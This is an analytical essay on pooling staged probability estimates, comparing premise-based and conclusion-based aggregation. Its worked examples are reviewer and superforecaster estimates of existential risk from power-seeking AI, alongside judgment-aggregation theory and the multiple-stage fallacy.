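At the second stage, pooling the conclusions gives the lower figure. Reviewers who thought the systems likely by 2070 tended to see weaker incentives to build them (the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.43). For example, Aschenbrenner gave 25% on the first question and 80% on the second, while Thorstad gave 75% and 20%.

The later stages more than reverse this. The correlation between answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment is 0.91. All four reviewers who gave disempowerment more than 60% gave alignment difficulty at least 70%, while the other five gave alignment difficulty at most 65%. On the stages about control of the systems, the reviewers look something like Aida and Bjorn.

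Their comments suggest one reason. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on or correlates with warning shots, and Nanda wanted the report to treat warning shots as a separate variable. An early question about them might have concentrated some of the disagreement in a single answer, as the question about weak institutions did in the earlier example. The reviewers never answered such a question, so the table can't show how much of the gap it would have removed.

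The group could weight each reviewer's estimate at each stage by the product of that reviewer's estimates for the earlier stages. The published stage figures would then multiply to 11.2%. At the disempowerment stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland would together have 59% of the weight, and the pooled figure would be 74% instead of 53%. Thorstad would have almost no influence on that figure, because he put alignment difficulty at only 0.1%.

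The premise-based figure also depends on how the questionnaire divides the argument. If neighbouring stages are merged in pairs, leaving three, the stage averages multiply to 5.9%. If the first three stages form one question and the last three another, the result is 7.3%. The first grouping changes the figure only slightly and the second changes it more, which fits the table, since much of the covariance is between alignment difficulty and the later stages. The average of the individual products is 11.2% however the stages are grouped.

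With only nine people, removing one can change either figure a lot. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates make up almost three-quarters of the sum behind the 11.2%. The premise-based result is 4.0% and the conclusion-based result 7.1% without Kokotajlo, compared with 7.8% and 12.6% without Thorstad. The conclusion-based result is at least 1.6 times the premise-based one in each case, so removing either reviewer does not change which is higher. The size of the gap could be quite different in another group, because these nine were not a random sample of any larger population.

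### The same answers under other pooling rules

The order of the two routes reverses if the group uses medians or the geometric mean of odds.

| Pooling rule | Pool each stage, then multiply | Pool the reviewers' products |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 1.2% | 1.2% |

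The median falls from 9.6% to 3.5% because the reviewers' lowest answers are spread over several stages. Garfinkel's lowest figure is 15% for alignment difficulty, Aschenbrenner's is 20% for disempowerment, and the anonymous reviewer's is 10% for power-seeking. Each of these was enough to keep the reviewer's product below 3%. The anonymous reviewer, for example, gave 80% or more at three stages, but their product was only 2.3%. At any one stage, though, most reviewers gave moderate or high figures, so the stage medians stay fairly high.

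The geometric mean of odds reverses the order for the same reason as with Aida and Bjorn. Thorstad's total is so close to zero that it pulls the pooled conclusion down more than his separate answers pull down the pooled stages. The unrescaled geometric mean of probabilities necessarily gives the same result, 1.2%, whether the stages or the conclusions are pooled, but the pooled probabilities don't add up to 100%.

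Thorstad's answers are also much of the reason that 1.2% is so low. Without him, the geometric mean of the products is 4.7%. His product is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the geometric mean of the other eight, so including him as one of nine people divides the result by the ninth root of 200,000, about 3.9. Leaving him out raises the linear pool of the products only from 11.2% to 12.6%. Someone using a geometric mean therefore needs to be sure that an answer such as 0.1% is a considered judgment, and someone using the linear pool needs to be sure that Kokotajlo's high figures are.

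### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, gave a group of them nearly the same questionnaire. They first wrote reviews and made forecasts on their own. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and where other superforecasters added theirs. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The published figure for each question is the median of everyone's latest forecasts at that point.

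| | Nine reviewers, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 63% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the stage medians | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Median stated total | 3.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for each stage gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, a 0.5% chance that it disempowers humanity, and a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe. When they were asked directly about existential catastrophe, their median answer was 1%, about five times as high. The reviewers' stated median, by contrast, was well below the product of their stage medians.

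The route also affects how far apart the two panels seem. The reviewers' probability for the catastrophe is about 46 times the superforecasters' if we compare the products, but 3.5 times if we compare the stated totals.

The superforecasters' fivefold gap could have two explanations, and the published medians can't distinguish between them. Individual forecasters may have stated totals above the products of their own answers, and the survey included a question about whether they had. But a gap can also arise when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people answer two stages with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The stage medians are both 10% and multiply to 1%, while each person's own answers multiply to 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

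If the same people answered every question, and each person's answers were consistent, the stage medians limit the median total to at most 5%. At least half of those people gave disempowerment a probability of 5% or less, so their totals couldn't exceed 5%. A median of 1% is well within that limit. The panel may also have changed from question to question, because other superforecasters joined on the platform.

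The medians don't show that some answers were hard to interpret. In the first-round forecasts, one person's figures appeared as 0.01% on several questions, although Carlsmith thought the written review supported answers such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer at all. Another person gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Wrongly recording an answer as 0.01% might not move a median at all, but it could change a geometric mean considerably.

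A reader who disagrees with the forecasters on one premise can change that figure and recalculate the product, but can't adjust the direct answer of 1% in the same way. Carlsmith regards the last premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. A reader who agrees can replace the median of 40% with Carlsmith's 95%, which raises the product to 0.5%.

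Good Judgment also asked a shorter version of the question. The median chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070 was 40%. Given AGI by then, the median chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 was 6%. The product is 2.4%. The later deadline and the different definition of the systems could explain why this is higher than 1%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer stages.

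### A survey that mixed people's answers

Bates's essay used a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites with many readers interested in AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates wrote the essay in 2022 for a competition about the probability of catastrophe once AGI exists, so the survey dropped the question of whether the technology would be possible by 2070. It added a question about whether people would deliberately direct an AI to cause human extinction, to separate misuse from loss of control, which brought the total to six stages.

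Bates took the method of mixing different people's answers from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, which applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 synthetic estimates, the simulation used a randomly chosen respondent's answer at each stage.

The simple mean of the synthetic estimates is a premise-based result, because independent draws leave no covariance between the stages. A commenter on the essay pointed this out, and Bates checked it by multiplying the six stage means. This gave 9.7%, close to the simulation's 9.6%. The small difference is unsurprising, given random sampling and some missing answers.

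Another commenter proposed multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic estimates. Bates did so.

| How each estimate was built | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage from a different random respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| All stages from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The type of average mattered more here than whether the simulation mixed different people's answers. Switching from the geometric mean of odds to the simple mean multiplied the result by 6 when answers were mixed and by 7.5 when they were not. Keeping each person's answers together multiplied the simple mean by 1.8 and the geometric mean of odds by 1.4.

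The essay's headline figure was 1.6%. Bates contrasted it with 18.7% and attributed the fall to uncertainty that other analysts had neglected. But Bates also applied the geometric mean of odds at different points in the two calculations. The 18.7% comes from pooling the estimates for each stage and then multiplying the results, whereas the 1.6% comes from multiplying the stages first and then pooling the products. Bates acknowledged changing the method partway through the calculation to highlight the difference. Aida's and Bjorn's answers showed a similar drop, from 21% to 0.4%, when the geometric mean was applied to the conclusion instead of the stages. Under the simple mean, adding the uncertainty made almost no difference, because the simulation returned the product of the stage means.

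The 1.6% comes from pooling the conclusions of 5,000 imaginary respondents, so it is not premise-based aggregation in the usual sense, even though it involves mixing answers stage by stage. The corresponding premise-based figure is 18.7%, and the conclusion-based figure for the real respondents is 2.3%.

Bates also found that the answers looked consistent, because the respondents' pooled estimate of the overall risk roughly matched the product of their pooled stage estimates. But if the pooled direct estimate was near 18.7%, while the respondents' own products pooled to 2.3% by the same rule, many respondents must have given overall estimates well above what their stage answers implied. Two pooled figures can therefore agree even when individual respondents' answers are very inconsistent.

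### How much the low answers mattered

About half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. The high estimates have a lot of influence on the simple mean, with those at or above 50% contributing at least 2.5 of its 9.6 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to estimates near zero, which are common because a single low draw can shrink the whole product.

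Bates presented the results as a distribution over low-risk and high-risk worlds. Several commenters objected that this reading requires the simple mean. In the simulation, 7.6% of the estimates were above 35%. If that means there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%, those worlds alone contribute more than 2.6 percentage points to the overall probability, more than the entire headline figure of 1.6%. Bates replied that both averages were defensible, expressed a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and said that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any single figure.

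The objection is correct on that reading. The geometric mean might still be a reasonable summary of a crowd's opinions, but it isn't the probability of catastrophe for someone who assigns those chances to those worlds. The reply does have some merit for planning. A funder facing either very low or very high risk might want to find out which before choosing a strategy, and couldn't see that option from either average.

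Extreme answers pulled the 1.6% down. When a commenter asked what would happen without them, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Thorstad's answers had a comparable effect on the reviewers' geometric mean. Bates had already changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because 0% and 100% have no usable odds. An answer of 99.9% stayed as it was, so it counted as more certain than an original 100%.

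### The defence of independence

Bates conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle" when parameters are correlated, and called the Aida and Bjorn example the strongest argument against applying it to AI risk. The essay defends the method with three claims. First, Bates knew of no strong theoretical case that particular stages of the model are closely correlated. Second, the respondents' answers were only modestly correlated, and most of the significant correlations involved the question about alignment. Third, a shorter model, with some closely related steps merged to leave four parameters, produced a similar geometric mean and still put substantial weight on low-risk worlds.

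The first claim is mainly about the events and doesn't answer the objection, which is about how some people tend to worry more than others at several stages.

The correlations between answers are direct evidence about that tendency. Even modest correlations can matter, because small effects from many pairs of stages can add up, as they did for the two people who gave 60% and 40% at every stage. A reader who checks the pairs one by one can easily miss this.

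The shorter model is a better test because merging steps keeps more of each person's answers together. Its geometric mean was largely unchanged, but very low-risk worlds were less common. That supports Bates's claim that the skewed distribution is not just a product of having six stages. But the model still drew its four answers from different people, so it doesn't test what happens when all of a person's answers stay together.

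The comparison with unmixed answers does show this. Bates concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, "give or take", and considered that tolerable in an analysis where opinions differed by factors of ten or more. This is a fair defence of the broad claim that many respondents' answers implied low risk, but a weaker defence of the 1.6% itself. Correcting for the correlation could double that figure to 3.2%, and the competition offered prizes for moving the organisers' probability past certain thresholds, including 3%.

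### Stage-by-stage estimates since 2025

More recent work has applied staged estimates to narrower risks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. Nine took part, each giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts revised their answers after a workshop led by superforecasters.

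The experts had to assume that the previous step of the attack had succeeded and that a particular test task was the hardest the AI could solve. Conditioning on the previous step is enough in this model, because an attack that has failed at any step cannot go on to succeed. Ten factors with five tasks each would have required 50 sets of figures from each expert, so the team did not ask about probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI.

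The simulation's average is conclusion-based, since each run uses one expert's answers. It was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated totals because a minority of very high totals raised it a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates raised the reviewers' average in the same way. Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrative and publish no premise-based total for comparison.

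The team also had a language model answer as five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes taking the arithmetic mean of the five simulated experts' answers to each question. Multiplying those means would be premise-based aggregation, so the project contains both approaches.

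Using one expert's estimates at a time preserves the covariance across experts, but doesn't capture every link between the factors. The methodology paper acknowledges that criminals might launch more attacks if the attacks were more likely to succeed, and that the model doesn't measure this relationship. Capturing it would also require linking each expert's distributions for the two factors.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a simpler conditional estimate. It asked experts to suppose that AI advances rapidly by 2030, and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of one from any cause at 15%. The Institute calculated the ratio between each respondent's two answers, and reports that experts attribute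 roughly two-thirds of the risk to AI. Calculating each ratio separately keeps a respondent's answers together, as conclusion-based aggregation does. Dividing the first median by the second also gives two-thirds here, but the two methods can give different results.

Experts on catastrophic AI risk often dispute the structure of a scenario as well as its numbers, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Soares's missing row in the reviewers' table is a small example. Panelists who divide the path into different stages can still pool their totals if they agree on the outcome, but they need a shared list of stages to pool their estimates for each stage.

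For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes asking experts how much AI would help at each stage of an attack and combining the stage distributions by simulation and multiplication. It recommends including biosecurity experts, weapons specialists and people who work on biodefence. Members of such a panel would know different amounts about different stages, which is a reason to consider pooling the stages separately. The simulation's mean would be premise-based, like Bates's 9.6%, if it drew each stage from a different expert, and conclusion-based, like the 17.3%, if it drew all the stages from one expert at a time. If a safety threshold fell between two such figures, the same expert answers would put the risk above the threshold under one method and below it under the other.

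## Which route is more likely to be right

When the two routes put the same risk on opposite sides of a threshold, a panel needs to know which figure to trust. Nobody can score forecasts of an existential catastrophe, so researchers have used models in which they assume what is true and how reliably each member detects it, then calculate how often each route gives the right answer. Most of these models cover yes-or-no votes.

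### Committees that vote on reasons

The models build on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when an odd number of voters judge whether a proposition is true, each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

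Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, extend this to a decision with two premises. A university department should give a candidate tenure only if both their teaching and their research are good enough. Suppose the candidate has a 50% chance of meeting each standard, independently of the other. Each of three voters judges each standard correctly 60% of the time, whether or not they are right about the other one.

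If the department votes on the premises, each majority is right 65% of the time. A candidate who meets both standards gets tenure only if both majorities are right, which happens 42% of the time. If the department votes on tenure directly, each voter recognises such a candidate 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and a majority of the three does so 30% of the time. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

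| Standards the candidate meets | How often this occurs | One voter is right | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 36% | 42% | 30% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 76% | 77% | 85% |
| Neither | 25% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| All candidates | 100% | 68% | 71% | 73% |

Conclusion voting is more likely to be right overall because it does better when the right answer is no. People can reach that answer even when they misjudge the premises. Suppose tenure requires both good teaching and good research, and a candidate is a good teacher but a bad researcher. A voter who gets both judgments backwards still correctly votes against tenure.

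Bovens and Rabinowicz also compare how often each method is right for the right reasons. Premise voting gets both standards right 42% of the time, while most voters are each right about both only 30% of the time. Premise voting can't do worse on this measure, because if most voters are right about both standards, most are right about each, but the reverse doesn't hold. The reasons can matter in practice because a panel that correctly expects no catastrophe, but is wrong about which stage will prevent it, may recommend spending money on the wrong safeguards.

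When any correct answer counts, conclusion voting tends to do better if the group is small, the voters are not very reliable, and the premises are unlikely to be true. In the longer *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), Bovens and Rabinowicz still prefer premise voting in most cases. In this example, with 101 voters instead of three, premise voting is right about 98% of the time and conclusion voting 75%.

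That 75% is no better than a department would achieve by refusing everyone. The large department refuses almost everyone, because only about 36% of its members recognise a candidate who deserves tenure. With three voters, refusing everyone would give the right answer more often than either method. Conclusion voting has the advantage there because it is biased towards no, which helps when the conclusion is usually false. The conclusion of an argument with several doubtful stages is also usually false, but a panel that misses a real danger does more harm than one that raises a false alarm. Counting correct verdicts is therefore a poor test for such a panel. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how unequal harms would affect the comparison.

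List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* treats the two kinds of error separately. A large group that votes on the conclusion very rarely raises a false alarm, but it also rarely recognises a true conclusion unless each voter is right about all the premises more than half the time. This requires each voter to be right about each premise more than 71% of the time with two premises, or 89% with six. Below these same thresholds, the two routes tend to conflict. Voting on the premises requires only slightly more than 50% reliability on each premise, however many there are.

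List also considers letting members specialise. If 50 people split in half and each half judges one premise, the majorities become less reliable because fewer people judge each premise. But people who were right 60% of the time need to improve only to about 64% to make up for this. With four premises and 52 people, they need to reach 69%.

### The best unbiased procedure

In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) drop some of these assumptions. They let the premises have any starting probabilities, depend on one another, and be linked to the decision by any logical rule. They ask which procedure is most likely to judge all the premises and the decision correctly.

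The comparison covers only unbiased procedures, which treat a premise and its opposite alike. If the department asked whether the teaching was inadequate instead of adequate, and every voter reversed their answer, an unbiased procedure would reverse the group's answer too. This excludes rules such as refusing everyone. If voters are right more than half the time, premise voting beats every other unbiased procedure.

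The proof starts with the case where every combination of true and false premises is equally likely. The best guess is then the combination that the votes make most probable. Since a voter's errors on different premises are independent, that combination matches the majority on each premise, which is also the result of premise voting. Hartmann and Sprenger then show that the reliability of an unbiased procedure doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, so premise voting remains the best whatever those probabilities are.

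Hartmann and Sprenger also think Bovens and Rabinowicz's right-reasons comparison was unfair, because it counted conclusion voting as a failure whenever no single set of opinions had an absolute majority. They instead let the most popular complete set of opinions win, with one member's opinion breaking ties. In the three-voter example, this raises conclusion voting's success rate from 30% to 39%, compared with 42% for premise voting. They report that the advantage of premise voting is often small.

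### Members who vote strategically

So far we have assumed that everyone votes honestly. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that premise voting gives people a reason not to. Someone who opposes tenure but fears that others will accept both premises might vote against a premise she accepts.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study members who all want the right decision but choose their votes strategically. They look at equilibria, in which no member could improve the expected result by changing strategy alone. Whatever such a group can achieve by voting on the outcome, it can also achieve by voting on the premises. Members who would have voted yes can all mark the same combination of premises that implies yes, and the others a combination that implies no. The premise ballot then works exactly like a vote on the outcome.

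Voting on the premises also lets members convey more information. In one example with three members and three premises, the group decides wrongly 17.2% of the time when members use the best strategy for voting on the outcome, and 12.5% of the time when they vote honestly on the premises.

In large groups, this advantage almost always shrinks to nearly nothing, because strategic members can correct for the bias towards no that made the large department refuse everyone. Suppose each member votes for tenure whenever both standards look satisfied to them, and also votes for it at random 28% of the time when they don't. About 54% of the votes will then favour a candidate who meets both standards, and at most 45% will favour any other candidate, so the majority in a large enough group is almost always right. Conclusion voting therefore did badly in the earlier models partly because they assumed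 that members report their own verdicts without allowing for how the group will use them.

### How a panel on AI risk differs

All these models assume that members have independent signals about the truth. But the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument had all read the same report, and many people who forecast AI risk follow the same debates. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can still be right more often than a single voter when opinion leaders have influence, as long as it isn't overwhelming. At the extreme, if all 101 voters copy a source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

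The models also apply only if voters do better than chance on each premise. A department could check this against how its past appointments turned out, but there is no such record for questions like whether a power-seeking AI system that had caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone. If the panel's members are more likely to be wrong than right about a premise, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

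The third difference is that forecasters give probabilities instead of votes, which removes the advantage that premise voting had in large groups. Suppose a large panel starts at 50% for each of two independent premises and, as before, each member judges each premise correctly 60% of the time. Members report 60% for a premise that looks true to them and 40% for one that looks false. If both premises are true, the average is about 52% for each, and the product is 27%. The members' individual estimates of the conclusion also average 27%, because errors on one premise are unrelated to errors on the other, so the covariance across members is close to zero. Averaging therefore gives the same figure by either route, under the same assumptions that gave premise voting 98% and conclusion voting 75%.

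That figure is also far too low. The panel started at 25% for both premises, and the combined evidence of 101 such members would usually justify a probability above 99%. Averaging either the premises or the conclusions uses very little of that evidence.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

The two routes differ when members know about different premises. Suppose two independent premises each start at a 50% probability. Jonas learns that the first is true, Kira learns that the second is true, and neither tells the other.

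| | First premise | Second premise | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Kira | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Together, Kira and Jonas have enough evidence to be certain of the conclusion. Pooling their estimates of the conclusion gives 50%. Averaging their estimates of each premise gives 75% × 75%, or 56%, which is only slightly closer to 100%. Averaging counts Kira's 50% for the first premise against Jonas's estimate, although she gave 50% only because she has no evidence about that premise.

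The example is a version of one in Pivato's *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* (2008), where two jurors are trying to locate a point in a square. One knows it is in the western half, and the other knows it is in the southern half. Each gives the southwest quarter a 50% chance, but together they could be sure the point is there.

Pivato also gives a formula for combining evidence. For two members with independent evidence, it is

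combined probability = first member's probability × second member's probability / starting probability

The formula works if the evidence is independent both before and after supposing that the event is true or, more generally, if that supposition leaves the degree of dependence unchanged. For the first premise, the formula gives 100% × 50% / 50% = 100%, and the second premise works the same way. Multiplying the two results gives 100% for the conclusion. This is still premise-based aggregation, but it combines evidence instead of averaging opinions.

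The gain is smaller when the evidence is weaker. If Jonas's evidence raised the first premise only to 80%, and Kira's raised the second to 80%, both bottom lines would be 40%. Averaging the premises would give 42%, and combining the evidence premise by premise would give 64%.

The formula can also work on the bottom lines. The conclusion started at 25%, and 50% × 50% / 25% is again 100%. But whoever does the pooling then has to know more about how the members reached their figures. Suppose Kira had learned the same thing as Jonas, that the first premise is true. Both bottom lines would still be 50%, and the formula would still give 100%, although the right answer would now be 50%. Their estimates for the premises would differ between the two cases, which is a strong reason to collect those estimates even from a panel that will pool its conclusions.

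Talking can achieve the same thing. Suppose Jonas knows that Kira has checked the second premise, but doesn't know what she found. When she announces 50% for the conclusion, he can work out that the premise is true, because otherwise she would have said 0%. Kira can reason the same way about the first premise, so both move to 100%.

This doesn't always work. In Pivato's second example, applied to Jonas and Kira, they estimate the probability that the premises are either both true or both false. Each says 50% and would have said so whatever they had found, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. To learn from each other, they would have to share what they found.

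### Unanimity for different reasons

Jonas and Kira agree on 50%, but for different reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreement shouldn't bind a group. He criticises the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, and welcome that. The others value the tradition and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. The two groups disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, and the disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and concludes that an international organisation should not use it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

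Theorists of group decisions still use this idea. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems to disagreements about tastes and beliefs that cancel out in this way. Dietrich and List also draw on the idea for their weaker requirements about unanimous certainty.

The bridge case depends partly on a clash of values, which a forecasting panel may not have. Mongin also has an argument that involves only probabilities. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball says 90%.

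If both say 10%, they must both have drawn white balls, so the number is two and the event is certain, but all the usual averages would give 10%. Mongin concludes that a group needn't adopt a probability judgment just because all its members share it, and he questions the linear pool for the same reason. The difficulty disappears here if the two people hear each other's answers and update, because both will then say 100%.

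Agreement on the total therefore doesn't show that either the shared figure or the premise-based figure is right. In the earlier example, two people both put the risk at 5%, one giving the two stages 10% and 50% and the other 50% and 10%. Averaging the stages gives 30% × 30%, or 9%. If both people treated the stages as independent, started at 50% for each, and then each found separate evidence that lowered a different stage to 10%, their combined evidence puts both stages at 10% and the total at 1%. If they instead started at 10% for each stage and each found evidence that raised a different one to 50%, the total is 25%. The same four estimates can support a total well below 5% or well above it, depending on what the two people believed before they saw their evidence, but averaging the stages gives 9% in both cases.

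### When accuracy carries over from one stage to the next

The case for pooling premises assumes that a person's answer at one stage is no evidence of whether to trust them at another. Dietrich and List state this in one of their arguments for pooling each premise separately. They suggest that once we know what someone believes about a premise, that person's other beliefs add no relevant information about it.

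Pooling the premises fails if members have rival worldviews. For example, someone who is right that institutions are weak may be right about both whether companies will release a dangerous system and whether governments will contain it. Combining that person's answer to the first question with an opponent's answer to the second loses the connection between each person's answers.

For someone betting on Ana and Ben's accident, 25% was the right figure if the same person is right at both stages, and 17.5% if being right at one says nothing about the other. To cover the cases in between, let c be the chance that whoever is right at the first stage is also right at the second. If a different person is right each time, the probability of the accident is 8% or 12%, which averages 10%. The best estimate is therefore

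c × 25% + (1 − c) × 10%

This equals the premise-based result when c is 50% and the conclusion-based result when c is 100%. When c is 75%, it is about 21%, halfway between the two results.

With more stages, even imperfect carry-over can change the answer a lot. Pooling Aida and Bjorn's premises gave 2.6%, and pooling their conclusions gave 47%. If whoever is right at one stage has a 90% chance of being right at the next, the answer is about 29%.

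The voting models don't capture this advantage of pooling conclusions. As Bovens and Rabinowicz note, premise voting is better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons only if a voter's competence on one premise is at least partly independent of their competence on the other. If each voter were always right about both premises or wrong about both, the same people would make up both majorities, and the two methods would always agree. When probabilities are averaged instead, the same pattern makes the conclusion-based figure better.

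Accuracy may carry over between some stages but not others. Someone who understands how AI systems behave could be right about both alignment difficulty and power-seeking, but not much more likely than others to be right about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. A panel could multiply each member's answers for the first five stages, pool those products, and pool the last stage separately. For the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report, this gives about 10%, compared with 11.2% for pooling the products of all six stages and 5.6% for pooling every stage separately.

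### Finding out which case holds

The reviewers' answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment were correlated, but this doesn't show that a reviewer who is right about one is more likely to be right about the other. Rival theories would produce such a correlation, and so would differences in temperament alone. A habitual pessimist will give high figures at every stage, and may be right at one and wrong at the next. If temperament explains the correlation, c is near 50%, and the premise-based figure is the better estimate even if the covariance is large.

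A panel can learn more by asking for reasons. If a member cites the same consideration at several stages, such as the likely speed of progress, those answers are probably right or wrong together. If members cite facts that the others hadn't seen, the panel should combine that evidence before averaging any estimates. Asking what estimate each member started from also helps, because the two people at 5% could support either 1% or 25% depending on the answer.

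Early stages that have already resolved provide another way to test whether accuracy carries over from one stage to the next. If the first failure happens and accuracy does carry over, the group should reweight Ana and Ben as before, which raises its estimate for the second failure from 35% to 50%. Otherwise the estimate stays at 35%. But one more outcome would hardly settle which assumption was right. If the second failure also happened, the odds in favour of carry-over would rise by a factor of only 1.4 (50 / 35). A reliable answer would need many pairs of related questions, to check whether the people who did better on the first question also did better on the second. Forecasting tournaments could provide such pairs, although accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to questions about unprecedented events.

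Even if accuracy did carry over between stages, the first stage would tell us little about which reviewers to trust. If the relevant AI systems became possible and we weighted each reviewer by the probability they had given to this, the average for alignment difficulty would rise only from 52% to 57%. Thorstad and Levinstein both gave the first stage 75%, so that outcome could not help us choose between Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty and Levinstein's 65%. The reviewers disagree most about later stages, and a panel can't wait for those to resolve.

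### What shared evidence changes

Combining evidence premise by premise is risky when members have seen the same evidence. Suppose Jonas and Kira know only one study, which both have read and which raised each of two premises from 50% to 80%. The right probability for the conclusion is 64%, and both routes give it under the linear pool. Someone who mistook their reports for independent evidence would multiply the odds for each premise, 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, and get 94% for each premise and 89% for the conclusion. Pivato warns about this kind of double counting. If two jurors have nearly the same knowledge, the second adds almost nothing, and a good method would largely discount one of them.

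If members rely on the same study, neither route can correct an error in it. Shared evidence tends to bring members' answers closer together, so the two routes may give nearly the same figure even if the study is wrong.

Sharing evidence also changes the likely source of any remaining disagreement. Before members talk, one may give a low figure because of a fact the others don't know. After they have exchanged what they know, they are more likely to disagree because they interpret the same material differently. Rival worldviews then explain the disagreement better than private evidence does, which gives more reason to keep each person's answers together.

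## Errors in judging the stages and errors in judging the whole

Keeping each person's answers together doesn't help if everyone makes the same kind of mistake. Critics of staged estimates say that people give most stages too little probability, which makes the product too low however a panel pools the estimates. Experiments suggest that people who judge an outcome directly often estimate too high.

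### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

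Yudkowsky thinks Silver did not really imagine how the later stages would look if Trump reached them. People tend to raise their estimate of a candidate's strength much less when they merely suppose the candidate has won four contests than when they watch it happen.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. The markets' 75% implied something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. This reluctance lets a forecaster push almost any overall estimate towards zero by listing more stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. Forecasters can also overlook other paths to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place.

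Small shortfalls compound quickly.

| Probability given at every stage | Total for three stages | Total for six stages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 85% | 61% | 38% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Someone who should say 95% at each of six stages, but says 85% to avoid sounding overconfident, gets an overall probability of 38% instead of 74%.

Avoiding extreme answers makes the total too low when most stages are likely, but can make it too high when most are unlikely. Suppose each of a person's answers lands halfway between the right figure and 50%. If the right figure is 90% at all six stages, they say 70% each time and get a total of 12% instead of 53%. If the right figure is 20% at every stage, they say 35% and get 0.18% instead of 0.006%, which is almost thirty times too high.

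One election is also weak evidence about a method. Arbital concedes that a low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015, and says the mistake was probably in the later stages. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given the last two a combined probability of 75%, the total would have been 4.7%, about three times as high but still low.

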